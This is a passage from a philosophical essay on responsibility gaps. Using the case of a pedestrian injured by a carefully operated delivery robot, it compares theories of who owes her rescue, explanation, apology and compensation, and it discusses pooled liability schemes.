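The Harm Thesis also implies that people can infringe someone's claim despite taking care. In one of Lewinsohn's cases, a man sets off an explosion in a field to save his job, after making sure that nobody will be there. The blast is unforeseeably powerful and injures Lutz on the other side of town. Under the Harm Thesis, the man infringed Lutz's claim, but Lewinsohn finds it fairly intuitive that he did not wrong Lutz.

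Ana's operator is in a weaker position than this man, who justifiably believed that he would injure no one. The operator expects one injury a year. If the accidents happen independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − e⁻⁵, or more than 99 per cent. This matters because, as Lewinsohn points out, the law treats risking harm differently from causing it deliberately. Someone who deliberately destroys ten dollars' worth of another person's property to save his own life must pay for it, although he acted reasonably. If he instead reasonably exposes the other person to a risk, he may owe nothing when harm results. Lewinsohn adds that when harm is substantially certain, the case is no longer one of negligence. A fleet operator falls between the two, since it is nearly certain to injure *someone* but exposes each pedestrian to only a tiny risk. That near-certainty is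 probably the best argument that the operator infringed Ana's right not to be harmed, and the argument depends on what the operator knew.

### Wallace and Darwall on what people owe one another

Relational theories treat a moral duty as a link between two people. According to Wallace, in *The Moral Nexus*, the whole of interpersonal morality consists of requirements tied to claims that other people have against us. His model is a promise, such as one to comment on a friend's manuscript. His argument, as he summarises it in *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), goes roughly as follows:

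1. From the moral point of view, nobody matters more than anyone else.
2. Moral requirements constrain what a person may do. They are not just considerations to weigh against others.
3. Breaking a moral requirement gives other people grounds for blame.
4. If moral requirements are things that people owe to one another, this explains both the constraint and the blame, and treats everyone as an equal. Rival theories, such as utilitarianism, explain these features less well.

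Wallace thinks that one person can owe something to another without already having a connection to them, such as a friendship or an agreement, though many philosophers disagree. His example is that we owe it to strangers we meet on a pavement not to impede them. The operator could therefore owe Ana something even though neither had heard of the other.

But Wallace's theory does not allow a claim against no one. He argues that you should keep your promise to a friend even if breaking it would somehow lead other people to keep more of theirs, because the friend's claim is against you in particular. The book's section "Claims without Rights" concerns imperfect duties such as mutual aid, not the kind of claim Ana would need, which is one held against no agent.

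Ana does have a claim that the operator take proper account of her safety. In a review of Wallace's *The Moral Nexus*, Kumar (2020) explains that, on Wallace's view, whether an agent wrongs someone depends on whether the agent gave that person's claim its proper place in deciding what to do, not on what happens to the person as a result. If the operator took every reasonable precaution, it gave Ana's claim its proper place and so did not wrong her.

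Ana might also have a claim to repair after a blameless accident. Wallace derives claims from people's interests by borrowing from T.M. Scanlon's contractualism, which judges a moral principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. One principle might leave the loss with the victim, while another might make the operator pay. After the accident, Ana can object that the first would cost her 200,000 euros, while the operator can object only that the second would cost it 20 euros per robot, so Ana's objection seems much stronger.

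However, as Lewinsohn notes, Wallace judges conduct by its *expected* effects on each person. Suppose five million people share the pavements with the robots. Before the accident, each faces an expected loss of 4 cents a year, which gives them only a weak objection. But if the companies pass the cost of compensation on to the same people, each also pays only 4 cents. Most people would prefer to lose 4 cents for certain than to face a one-in-five-million chance of losing 200,000 euros, so the case for requiring compensation is probably still stronger, though by much less.

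Even then, the argument doesn't establish who should pay. Ana would get her 200,000 euros whether the operator, the developer or the state paid, so her objection to going without compensation gives no reason to prefer one of them. Choosing among them requires comparing *their* objections to paying, which depend on facts about the possible payers. The central difficulty for patient-centred accounts is that they can fully explain why Ana should receive repair without settling who should provide it.

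Wallace's treatment of poverty suggests a way to share the duty. As Kumar describes it, a person in need has a claim against each affluent person for a fair contribution to a collective effort, but not for help to her in particular. Ana could similarly claim that each robot company contribute to a scheme for injured pedestrians. Each company would then have a duty, but someone would have to calculate the shares and run the scheme. Kumar doubts that affluent people wrong each person in need by giving nothing. He thinks people in need can hold the affluent accountable simply because the affluent cannot justify their conduct to them. If so, Ana might properly blame a company for resisting a compensation scheme even though she had no claim against it.

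Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) gives more weight to the act of demanding. If a man is standing on your foot, you could point out that it hurts, which gives everyone nearby a reason to get him off. Or you could demand that he move, which gives him a reason that comes from your authority over how he treats you. Darwall argues that such a demand makes sense only if the man can recognise that authority and hold himself to the demand. Otherwise you are merely trying to make him move. Darwall thinks that people who make and accept such demands treat each other as having equal standing.

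If the robot had stopped with a wheel on Ana's foot, her pain would have given every passer-by a reason to lift it off. She could also have shouted "Stop!", and the robot might have responded, but only as a lamp responds to a switch. Darwall's account explains why the robot is the wrong addressee for her demands, but not who the right one is.

It is also unclear where the authority to demand comes from. Lewinsohn argues that if having a right just *is* having powers such as the power to demand compliance, the right cannot explain why someone has those powers. Gilbert (2025) similarly concludes in *Rights and Demands* that the main theories of claim-rights either allow a person to have a right without the standing to demand its object or presuppose that standing without explaining it. So even if Ana's interests gave her a right to repair, she would need a further argument to show that she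 could demand it.

### Goodin and the people a victim depends on

Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) comes closest to finding a duty-bearer in the victim's situation. He begins with special duties that nearly everyone accepts, such as those to children, friends, clients and people to whom we have made promises. One common view is that we have these duties because we took them on voluntarily. Goodin thinks this fits family duties badly, and offers another explanation:

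1. To be vulnerable is to depend on particular people for particular things. A small child depends on her parents for food, and a patient depends on his surgeon during an operation.
2. This dependence explains our special duties better than consent does.
3. So whenever one person's interests are vulnerable to another's actions and choices, the second has a special responsibility to protect them. The responsibility is greater the more that person can affect those interests.
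4. When someone depends on a group, its members have a responsibility to organise a scheme that protects that person, and to carry it out.

Dependence is always dependence on someone, so we should be able to identify who has the duty by finding out whom Ana depends on, regardless of who caused her injury.

Suppose Ana is lying in an empty street with a smashed phone when a man with a working phone walks by. She depends on him to call an ambulance, so he has a duty to call one, even though he has nothing to do with robots. After he calls, she depends mainly on the ambulance crew. If twenty people had stopped, she would have depended only slightly on each, since any of the others could have called. Goodin's principle for groups would require them to settle quickly who will call.

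The duty to explain works in a similar way. Only the operator has the logs of what the robot detected before it turned, so only the operator can tell Ana what happened. It therefore has a duty to tell her, however careful it was. If it transfers the logs to the developer, the duty passes to the developer. Deleting the logs would not free the operator from its obligation, because Ana depends on that choice too. Future victims also depend on its decision to record anything at all.

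In both cases, Goodin's model identifies a particular party able to do what the duty requires. It therefore avoids the central difficulty for rescue and explanation, even before any institution has assigned a duty.

The model works much less well for compensation. Any bank, billionaire or government could restore Ana's finances, and her dependence does not single out the operator. The model therefore justifies helping her because she is in need, but not compensating her because a robot injured her.

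However, Ana does depend on the legislature for a compensation scheme that binds every robot company, because only the legislature can create one. Goodin's principles therefore give it a responsibility to protect people like her by setting one up, even though it did not cause her injury. This responsibility is the kind of reason she lacked for her claim that someone assign the duty.

Goodin's approach isn't quite enough, because a responsibility to protect someone's interests may not be a duty *owed to* that person. The approach is broadly consequentialist. If the legislature spent its time and money first on a group in greater danger, it would be following his principles, and Ana could not say that it had wronged her.

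### Answers owed to people affected by AI

Philosophers who write about AI have applied patient-centred ideas mostly to explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) observes that the traditional conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, concern only the agent. He adds the "responsibility patient", the person to whom the agent must answer.

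1. Machines cannot be responsible, so responsibility for what they do stays with people.
2. Being responsible includes being able to answer those affected when they reasonably ask "Why?"
3. People who cannot explain what their AI system did cannot give that answer.
4. So those who develop and use AI need systems that are transparent enough for them to explain its decisions to other people.

The last step makes explanation a duty of people rather than a software feature. A system that prints out technical reasons helps only if someone can use them to answer the person affected. Coeckelbergh says the person explaining should select what the other person wants and needs to know, and he suggests asking those who might be affected what that is. He doesn't demand a complete causal history, since people rarely give or expect one. Ana would probably ask why the robot turned and whether it will do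 so again, rather than ask about its numerical weights.

He concludes that "developers and users of AI owe those affected by AI an answer". That covers many people, and he accepts that it is still an open question which of them are responsible. For the Uber crash in Arizona, he lists the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state regulator. He adds that there are "many things" as well as many hands, since the cause may be a faulty sensor and not the AI. In Ana's case, the man who ordered his dinner is a user, but he has nothing to explain. Goodin's model is a useful supplement because it directs her to whoever holds the logs.

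Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue in *Find the Gap* that, contrary to the usual diagnosis of the responsibility gap, a lack of knowledge or control cannot be what makes autonomous systems distinctive. They cite psychological research suggesting that people often lack control over their own behaviour and don't know why they acted, yet we hold one another responsible anyway. They think we do this largely to make people more responsible in future, and that it works because other people's anger and disappointment affect them. Autonomous systems lack someone who is vulnerable in this way. Goodin was concerned with the victim's vulnerability, whereas Vallor and Vierkant think the party who answers to her must be vulnerable too.

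They compare two wrong diagnoses, each of which leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a clinician misses the disease and cannot say why, even in hindsight, but she and the patient both know that she must answer for the mistake. In the second, the patient uploads his test results to an autonomous system. A medical professional on a large team of engineers and data scientists checks samples of the system's output. No one on the team has met the patient, and it is unclear who should answer to him for the mistake.

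Vallor and Vierkant write that "someone must have this duty", since otherwise there can be no exchange between a victim and a responsible party. The exchange does require someone to have the duty, but that doesn't show that anyone has it, just as chess requires a second player but doesn't oblige anyone to play.

In a variation on the second case, one medic invents, builds and deploys the diagnostic system by herself. She understands its mistake no better than the team did, yet she is clearly the person who must answer for it. This is good evidence that the problem comes from dividing work among many people, and it suggests that companies could partly solve it by appointing someone to answer. But that person needs some power to act. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who faces stranded passengers but can only point them to an app. If the operator connects Ana to a call centre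 whose staff can neither open the logs nor approve a payment, they can listen to her complaint but do little about it.

Vallor and Vierkant, like Kiener, think someone can be answerable without being at fault. If I borrow a friend's car and another driver scrapes it after I have parked it safely, I owe my friend an account of what I saw and some help with the police report. Similarly, the operator could owe Ana an account of the accident and help with her paperwork. But I have these duties because my friend trusted me with her car, and Vallor and Vierkant say the answerable party must be someone whom the victim expressly or implicitly trusted to take care. Ana never entrusted anything to the operator, unless walking past a robot counts as implicit trust. The claims Wallace describes between strangers would avoid this problem because they don't depend on earlier trust.

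Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, argues that people's demands for answers from some devices are worth satisfying. Vallor and Vierkant reply that exchanging information leaves out the emotional part of holding someone responsible. Whether this matters depends on what the victim wants. A victim may learn from a log file why a robot turned, but may also want someone to feel remorse. The payer's feelings matter much less for compensation, since 200,000 euros will cover the same bills whether or not the company feels any shame. Vallor and Vierkant describe their diagnosis as precise but admit that their solution is incomplete.

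### Who counts as a victim

All these accounts assume that we can tell who the victim is. An American case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), shows that this can be difficult. A railway guard carelessly pushed a passenger who was boarding a moving train. The passenger dropped a package that turned out to contain fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf further down the platform. The court ruled against her because, Judge Cardozo reasoned, the guard could not have foreseen any danger to her and so had breached no duty to *her*, though he may have breached one to the passenger.

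As with the lie about the bridge, Cornell thinks the guard wronged Palsgraf even though she had no right that he take care for her safety. Scott Hershovitz, reviewing Cornell's 2015 article for Jotwell, explains that on this view rights determine who can demand something beforehand, while wrongs determine who has special standing to complain afterwards. In *Flanders v. Cooper*, one of Cornell's examples, a father alleged that a physical therapist's hypnosis had given his daughter false memories, leading her to accuse him of sexual abuse. The therapist owed duties about the treatment only to the daughter, but it would make sense for the father to demand an apology. Cornell has since defended the view in a book, which argues against Darwall and Wallace, among others, according to Molina (2026) in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell*.

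Everyone involved in Ana's accident behaved properly, so Cornell's view could help her only if a wrong committed elsewhere led to her injury. Hershovitz's main objection casts doubt on even that. He imagines that the therapist treats the daughter competently but improperly tells her about another patient's abuse, which leads her to accuse her father falsely. On his way to see his lawyer, the father, driving carefully, hits a child. It seems absurd to say that the therapist's breach of confidentiality wronged that child. Robots have long supply chains, in which small wrongs are common. If a supplier delivered a part late and the robot therefore reached Ana's street at a different time, Cornell's view might imply that the supplier wronged her, and she would then have someone to complain to, but chosen more or less at random.

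Lewinsohn raises a deeper problem for theories that identify victims by their interests, including Raz's and Wallace's. He thinks Cardozo's decision reflects a rule about danger zones. If an act creates an unreasonable risk for anyone who will be in a certain building tomorrow at noon, the agent owes a duty to everyone who is actually there. Suppose all the evidence suggests that Hector will be in the building and Bertha across town, but they have swapped places. The agent wrongs Bertha and not Hector, even though Hector seemed to be the one in danger.

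Lewinsohn argues that people's interests cannot explain who counts as a victim. Two people may be equally likely to enter the danger zone of an explosion, and an unexpectedly large blast may injure both equally even though only one is inside the zone. If the act has the same expected and actual effects on both, their interests must ground a duty to both or to neither. People have an interest in avoiding injury, but generally not in avoiding injury *inside the danger zone* in particular. Yet legal and moral practice often treats only the person inside as a victim. He concludes that social and institutional practices of accountability ultimately determine who counts as a victim, and that we should evaluate them as practices.

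This argument is strongest when two people suffer the same injury and only one has standing to complain. It is weaker in Ana's case, because no one else was hurt and her injury alone distinguishes her from other pedestrians. It is a stronger objection to Coeckelbergh's idea that people should answer to those "affected". After a plane crash, he says, these include the passengers, their families and friends, other staff and even the airline's managers. Some practice has to determine which of them can demand what.

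Lewinsohn's conclusion could also help Ana. He reserves the status of victim for people harmed by wrongful or culpable conduct, so she doesn't have it now. But if practices create such statuses, a society could extend some of the same entitlements to people injured by careful operators. It would have to justify the change by what the practice achieves, which involves more than Ana's interests.

### Rescue, explanation, apology and compensation

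A duty is enforceable if it has a known bearer, definite content, a forum that hears complaints and a way to compel performance. The table applies the first condition to Ana's case by showing who, on each account, owes her something.

| Account | Rescue | Explanation | Apology | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right not to be used or harmed | no one, beyond not harming her further | no one | the operator, if it harmed her | the operator, if it harmed her |
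| Wallace and Darwall | people nearby who can easily help | the operator, if withholding one is unjustifiable to her | no one, since no one disregarded her claims | some party, chosen by comparing objections |
| Goodin | the bystander with a phone | whoever holds the logs | no one in particular | the legislature, which must set up a scheme |
| Coeckelbergh | not covered | developers and users | not covered | not covered |
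| Vallor and Vierkant | not covered | anyone she trusted to take care | the same person | possibly the same person, amount unclear |

**Rescue** does best on the first two conditions because the bystander is easy to identify and it is obvious what he should do. The moral argument for helping is the same across countries, but the legal duty varies. France and Germany make it a crime to ignore someone in danger when one could easily help, while English law generally imposes no such duty on a stranger.

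It is reasonably clear, at least on Goodin's account, who owes Ana an explanation. What the explanation must cover becomes clear once she says what she wants to know. A court with the authority can order the operator to hand over its logs, but it may be harder to make the operator explain them in a way she understands.

Apology is more difficult. *In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker, 2017) argues that breaching a duty to someone injures her twice, by setting back her interests and by failing to recognise them. An apology addressed to her repairs the second injury. But the operator did recognise Ana's interests, so it has no such failure to apologise for. It could still express regret, as a decent driver would. A court could order the operator to read out a statement, but could not compel the sincerity that people usually want from an apology.

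Compensation presents the opposite difficulties. The amount is definite, and courts have centuries of experience making people pay. But these accounts don't settle who should owe the money, so Ana is left without the remedy that would be easiest to enforce.

None of the accounts supplies a forum or a way to compel anyone to act. This counts against them as moral theories only if having a right requires enforcement, as Susan James argues in *Rights as Enforceable Claims* (2003). Roughly, she thinks that a right should give its holder something she can secure, and that a duty nobody can be made to perform doesn't do this. So a person has a right only if she can effectively enforce her claim. This is stricter than O'Neill's view, which requires that someone have the duty but not that the system for enforcing it work. If Ana won a judgment against an operator with no assets, O'Neill could say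 that Ana had a right to the money, but James apparently could not.

The usual reply to James is that people can violate rights that no one enforces. Suppose police officers beat a prisoner in a country whose courts refuse to hear complaints against the police. Most people would say the officers violated his right not to be beaten. On James's view he had no such right, and a government could reduce the number of rights violations by closing more courts. She could answer that the officers did something terrible but that "right" is the wrong word for what the prisoner had. But people who campaign for courts in such a country usually say that the prisoner *already* has a right that the courts ought to protect, and her view implies that they are wrong.

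The reply seems correct. Enforcement greatly affects what a right is worth to its holder, but a right can exist without it. In the prisoner's case, however, officers owed him a duty and broke it. Rejecting James's view therefore helps people whose duty-bearer is unreachable or unidentified. It does not help Ana in the original case, because nobody yet owes her the money.

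## Choosing who should bear the duty

Ana would receive the same 200,000 euros whoever paid, so the reasons for choosing a payer have to come from facts about the possible payers. Most arguments appeal to one of five such facts.

| Principle | Rule | Whom it selects in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the risk | whoever introduced the danger pays for the harm | the operator, and less directly the developer and the user |
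| Profit | whoever gains from the activity bears its losses | the operator and the developer, but also customers and restaurants |
| Prevention | whoever could most easily prevent such accidents pays | the developer, who can change the software, or the operator, who can change routes and speeds |
| Ability to pay | whoever can best absorb the loss pays | the state, an insurer or any rich company |
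| Delegation | whoever handed the task to the machine answers for what it does | the operator, the developer and anyone who approved the robot |

### Where the principles fail

The operator seems a better candidate to bear the duty than a passer-by because the operator helped create the risk, but so did many other people. Kiener suggests that people who contributed more to a harm may have a stronger obligation to answer for it, and that a victim may fairly go to them first. But he accepts that the size of a contribution depends on one's theory of causation, and on some theories the person who ordered the dinner contributed as much as the person who wrote the software.

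In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) object that knowing about a risk does not make anyone responsible for the result. A man who flies on holiday knows that his plane may crash, but he is not responsible for his own death if it does. This is true, but the operator, unlike the holidaymaker, endangers strangers.

The profit principle is appealing because it would be strange for the operator to keep the earnings and leave Ana with the hospital bills. But under this principle, a start-up that loses money on every delivery would owe her nothing, even though its robots could injure her just as badly. Many people outside the companies also benefit. Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, imagines a cancer-detecting program that helps many patients but gives some of them false alarms. The government allows it only if one member of the development team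 accepts responsibility for all the harm. He thinks this is unjust because one person bears the risks of something that benefits many others. If we apply the profit principle consistently, everyone who benefits should share the cost.

If the party best able to prevent accidents has to pay for them, it has a reason to look for better precautions. This is a good argument where future pedestrians are concerned, but it has little bearing on Ana's accident, which reasonable care did not prevent. Da Silva points out that making people more cautious in future can leave the original gap open. The principle can also place the duty on the victim. If reflective vests for pedestrians cost less than better cameras for robots, Ana herself might be the party best able to prevent the accident.

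If the duty went to whoever is most able to pay, it would fall on banks and billionaires that have nothing to do with robots. Ability to pay works better for ruling out candidates, since there is no point in giving the duty to someone who cannot perform it.

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) defends the delegation principle at length. In one of her examples, a care home uses robots to help residents stand up. A resident named Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Nobody was steering the robot or foresaw the injury. Porter argues that responsibility still traces back to the people who delegated the lifting to a machine, because their decision to delegate makes up for their later lack of control and knowledge. These people include whoever delegated on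 the spot, presumably the home's manager or staff, and those who designed, constrained and approved the robot for the job.

In Ana's case, the operator delegated directly, while the developer and any authority that approved the robot delegated less directly. The customer probably doesn't bear the duty, because he ordered dinner and left others to decide how to deliver it. Excluding him is an advantage over the risk principle.

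Porter distinguishes blame from this kind of responsibility, which makes it appropriate to judge someone morally for the harm. Delegators deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the purpose of using the machine did not justify the risk. Ana could appeal to the last test. Delivering noodles is a less important purpose than lifting frail people, and if saving a courier's wages does not justify one injury a year, the operator was at fault. But if the purpose did justify the risk, the operator can accept that the harm traces back to it and still deny that it owes her money.

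Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reach a similar result by arguing from rights. They argue that a machine has no right of its own to act freely among people, because it cannot recognise the same right in others. Someone who uses a machine for their own goals lends it their right to act and remains responsible for how it behaves. The user is harder to identify here, because the robot serves both the operator's goal of making money and the customer's goal of eating. Their theory also mainly concerns blame and punishment. It relies on the idea that wrongdoers forfeit some of their rights, and an operator that took proper care does not seem to have forfeited any.

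Only the operator does reasonably well on all five principles, since a company with ten thousand robots can usually pay 200,000 euros. The developer comes close. For future accidents, the choice between them matters less than it might seem, because whichever company has to pay can include that expense in the price it negotiates with the other.

None of this proves that the operator owes Ana anything. Someone who thinks one of these principles already binds people morally will say the operator has owed her the money since the accident, while someone who treats them as advice to legislators will say only that the operator is the best candidate to bear the duty.

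### Stepping forward after the accident

The operator could also settle who bears the duty by volunteering for it. David Enoch, in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012), argues that people can, by an act of will, make themselves responsible for things they would not otherwise be responsible for, such as their child's actions or the unforeseen consequences of their own. He also thinks they sometimes have a duty to do so.

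Goetze (2021) explains in *Moral Entanglement* that this duty has two stages. Suppose Alex's teenage daughter commits an armed robbery through no fault of his. On Enoch's view, Alex is at first obligated only to *take on* obligations to the victims, such as apologising to them or helping them. If he refuses, his wrong is the refusal itself. People can take responsibility only for what lies at the edges of their own agency, which excludes, for example, the movements of the planets. The operator's robots probably fall within those limits for the operator, but they do not for a passer-by.

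If *D(x)* again means that *x* owes Ana repair, then Enoch's duty is a duty to make *D(x)* true. The operator can have that duty even while *D(x)* is false for every *x*, so it is consistent to say that nobody owes Ana repair and that the operator would do wrong by doing nothing. If the operator owes this duty to Ana, she has a claim that it take on a duty to repair her harm. This is like the claim to an assignment, but held against a company instead of a legislature. If the operator does not owe the duty to her, then in Hohfeld's terms it has only a power to give her a claim, and she has to wait and see whether it uses that power.

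Goetze thinks that Enoch's first stage is sometimes unnecessary. If Alex truthfully tells the victims that he robbed nobody and closes the door, one could criticise him for failing to take on an obligation to help, or simply for failing to help. If the second criticism is correct, he already had the obligation, and taking responsibility just means fulfilling it. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) applies this account to computing professionals. They are not to blame for the harm their autonomous systems cause, but their special connection to those systems obliges them to take responsibility for it.

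Most people would probably criticise Ana's operator for failing to help rather than for failing to declare itself responsible, so Goetze's version seems to fit her case better. It also contradicts the assumption that nobody owes her repair. But the obligation it creates is vague. Alex offers to help with medical bills, which is different from owing his daughter's victims the full amount, and an individual programmer could hardly owe Ana 200,000 euros. Goetze dismisses legal liability as a workaround that seems arbitrary. A rule that named a payer and a sum might well be somewhat arbitrary, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, but Ana could enforce it in court.

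A common objection to Enoch is that people cannot create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener answers this objection, at least for the responsibility to explain. On his view, many people are already answerable for an accident like Ana's, but the victim cannot question them all, and picking one would be arbitrary and unjust. If the operator's chief engineer volunteers, she permits Ana to question her, and doing so is no longer unjust. Kiener's book (2025) combines this view with an account of taking responsibility as a normative power, meaning an ability to change one's obligations by declaring that one does.

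The power does not extend to blame. As Da Silva reports, Kiener argues that blame requires fault, so volunteering for it is unnecessary for people who are at fault and has no effect for people who aren't. This counts against a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a senior military officer accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call that proposal a form of scapegoating.

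Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, want several parties to step forward together. In their central case, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to a program that is more accurate than he is and that classifies the tumour as benign. The program is wrong and the patient dies. Nobody can find out why it made the mistake, and the authors think this leaves some responsibility that belongs to no one. They propose that the parties voluntarily divide it up, which they call "responsibilization":

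- The clinicians and the hospital take responsibility for explaining the program's recommendations to patients and for answering for past harm. The radiologist might apologise, and the hospital might help to cover the family's losses.
- The programmers and their company take responsibility for anticipating errors and for correcting the program after one occurs.

In Ana's case, the operator would explain and pay, while the developer would retrain the robot. Lang and colleagues are unsure whether their proposal works outside medicine and mention self-driving cars as a doubtful case. They think it may suit settings with a clear organisational structure, which two companies with a contract might have.

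They call stepping forward "forced supererogation", a term from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. A person in this position has no merely acceptable option. She can either do something especially praiseworthy or do something wrong for which nobody can blame her. This category creates a problem for the victim. If the operator would wrong *Ana* by refusing to pay, then Ana had a claim all along and paying her is not generous. If refusing is wrong only in the way that giving nothing to charity is wrong, Ana has no special complaint when the operator offers nothing.

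Lang and colleagues think refusal is wrong because developers and hospitals knowingly chose a system that would sometimes err in ways nobody could explain. That reason suggests that the person harmed has a claim, since knowingly exposing other people to danger is a better basis for a duty than for an act of heroism.

Before anyone volunteers, Ana may have a claim to some help on Goetze's account and to an answer on Kiener's. On the other views, an offer of help may be admirable but not owed to her. These differences mostly disappear once the operator volunteers. If its director tells Ana that the company will pay her bills, she has a promise, and therefore an ordinary claim-right. In England she should ask for the promise in a deed, because courts there do not usually enforce a promise made for nothing in return.

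### Six conditions for asking someone to step forward

Da Silva argues that we should not try to fill every responsibility gap, because doing so places burdens on people who are not fully responsible. He proposes six conditions for calling on someone to fill a gap. They apply to Ana as follows.

1. The harm, or the threat of it, is more than trivial. His example of a trivial harm is a program that occasionally overcharges people a dollar for renting a film, since repaying them would cost more than it is worth. Ana's injury clearly qualifies.
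2. The gap was unavoidable, or there were good reasons to let it arise. He accepts gaps as a price of shipping and of early cancer detection. Takeaway dinners matter less, but towns tolerate far more dangerous vans to deliver them. If the robots were not worth the risk, it would have been better to keep them off the pavement. That advice comes too late for Ana, and Da Silva thinks the other five conditions can still guide us in such cases.
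3. Somebody is able to address the harm. Money would cover Ana's bills and lost earnings. Nobody could satisfy a wish to see the operator suffer, because a company does not feel its punishment.
4. Filling the gap would serve a purpose that belongs to responsibility, such as compensation, apology or explanation. Repairing Ana's loss counts, but satisfying the public's anger does not.
5. It is reasonable to ask some particular party. Da Silva imagines a licensing scheme under which developers must name a person who will answer for errors. One team has to choose, and it votes for its least popular member, who had only assisted. In Ana's case the operator passes this test, and the technician who switched the robot on that morning does not.
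6. No acceptable alternative would achieve the same purpose. If an insurance scheme could pay Ana without holding anyone responsible, Da Silva would prefer it. By assumption there is no such scheme, so it is appropriate to ask the operator.

The result under the sixth condition depends on which institutions a society has. If a compensation scheme existed, it would no longer be appropriate to ask the operator for the money. The operator would still be the appropriate one to ask for an explanation, because the scheme's administrators would not know why the robot turned.

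The six conditions establish only that Ana may properly call on the operator. Da Silva says that refusing such a call could itself be a wrong, but he does not work out when it would be, all things considered. So even if Ana meets all six, she may have a very reasonable request rather than a claim-right.

### Accepting liability before the robots go out

Da Silva reports that the philosopher Christian List wants someone to accept strict liability for an AI system before it goes on the market. He regards this as a second-best solution for systems that cannot be responsible themselves.

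If the operator had signed such an undertaking in January, it would have owed Ana 200,000 euros as soon as the robot hit her in June. She would not have had to prove fault or hope for a volunteer. This arrangement relies much less on goodwill, because a company that refuses to sign cannot deploy its robots.

Someone's agreement also supplies a reason that would otherwise be missing. Da Silva quotes List's warning that we cannot conclude that a party is responsible merely because this would help us to avoid a gap. A company that accepted liability in exchange for permission to operate has a weak complaint when the bill arrives. (Legislatures can also impose strict liability without asking anyone to agree, which requires a different justification.)

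The proposal's weakness is that it doesn't specify who "someone" must be. The team that nominated its least popular member followed a rule much like List's, and a robot company could have a subsidiary with a thousand euros in the bank sign on its behalf. The rule therefore has to say who may sign, and the principles above suggest a party that runs the activity, profits from it and has the money or insurance to pay. The proposal also wouldn't help Ana, whose accident happened before anyone had signed.

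Even a suitable signatory can fail to pay. Suppose the developer and the operator each agreed to cover half of any loss, and the developer goes bankrupt, leaving Ana 100,000 euros short. On Collins's account of exchanged commitments, the operator should cover as much of the shortfall as it can without ruining itself. A rival robot company would have to help only if it had joined the two in a commitment such as an industry pledge to look after injured pedestrians.

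Da Silva asks whether the people who steer a group should bear more of the duty than its other members. He sees no clear reason why they should, since we already considered their steering power when we asked who was responsible, and it was not enough to make them responsible. But if every member takes an equal share, many of them will be badly placed to apologise or explain. In Ana's case, the whole company should probably bear the cost, and its managers should do the explaining.

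### One loss of 200,000 euros or 10,000 charges of 20

Ana's operator runs the whole fleet of 10,000 robots, so taking 200,000 euros from it is the same as charging it 20 euros per robot for a year, though taking the full sum from one faultless party sounds much harsher. If each robot makes 4,000 deliveries a year, the cost is half a cent per delivery.

When ownership is divided among small firms, it matters whether each firm pays alone or contributes to a pool. Suppose that 100 firms each run 100 robots, and each firm can expect to injure someone about once a century. A firm that has to pay alone will probably pay nothing for decades and then 200,000 euros all at once, or 2,000 euros per robot. That could easily bankrupt it, leaving the victim with a valid claim against a firm with no money. If each firm instead pays 2,000 euros a year into a pool, the total of 200,000 euros covers the one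 injury expected each year.

Some years will be worse than average. If accidents happen independently, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the chance of two or more is 1 − 2/*e*, or about 26 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of paying every victim in a given year, the pool needs enough money for four injuries, or 80 euros per robot. A pool of 100,000 robots, with ten injuries in an average year, needs enough for eighteen, or only 36 euros per robot. Most of this is a reserve that carries over from year to year, so the average cost remains 20 euros. (A faulty update that reached every robot on the same day would make the accidents anything but independent, and could empty the pool.)

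Pooling also makes the choice of payer fairer. A firm whose robot hits someone may have taken the same care and created the same risk as a firm whose robot narrowly misses. If only the first firm pays, it loses 200,000 euros through bad luck. In a pool, each firm pays for the risk that its own robots create. The risk principle is hard to apply when dividing the cost of a single accident among everyone who contributed to it, but in a pool it leads to a definite charge of 20 euros per robot.

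Pooling the cost makes it affordable and protects victims if a firm becomes insolvent, provided that they have a claim on the pool and don't depend on its managers' goodwill. Pooling does not give victims an explanation, because the operator still holds the logs. An apology from the pool would also be odd, since the pool did nothing to Ana. And if investigators later discovered that the operator had skipped its brake checks, the operator would deserve blame even if the pool had paid promptly.

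Kiener's account suggests why answers differ from money in this respect. He rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where each person's slice shrinks as more people share it. Ten people who contributed to an accident can each be answerable for all of it, though some may have stronger reasons to answer than others. A debt is like a pie, because Ana should receive 200,000 euros in total, not from each of the ten.

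### Charging parties who did nothing wrong

The operator may object that it acted properly and that making it bear the duty would wrong it. Da Silva gives this objection some support. He thinks that if nobody is fully responsible for a harm, it is perverse to hold someone fully responsible just because leaving a wrong unattributed seems untidy.

Part of the protest is about reputation, and that part is justified if people treat payment as an admission of guilt. But they don't have to treat it that way, just as nobody concludes that car owners have injured someone because they pay insurance premiums.

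The rest of the operator's protest concerns money. But Ana acted properly too, and if nobody pays her, she bears the entire loss. No arrangement spares every faultless party, so a society has to choose which of them will pay and how much. The operator could answer that leaving a loss where it fell is different from taking someone's money to move it. A state does not obviously wrong a storm victim by declining to tax the neighbours. This difference matters less in Ana's case, because she did not choose to share the pavement with robots and the police would stop her if she tried to tip one over. Since the law protects the operator's activity, it can reasonably require the operator to pay for that protection.

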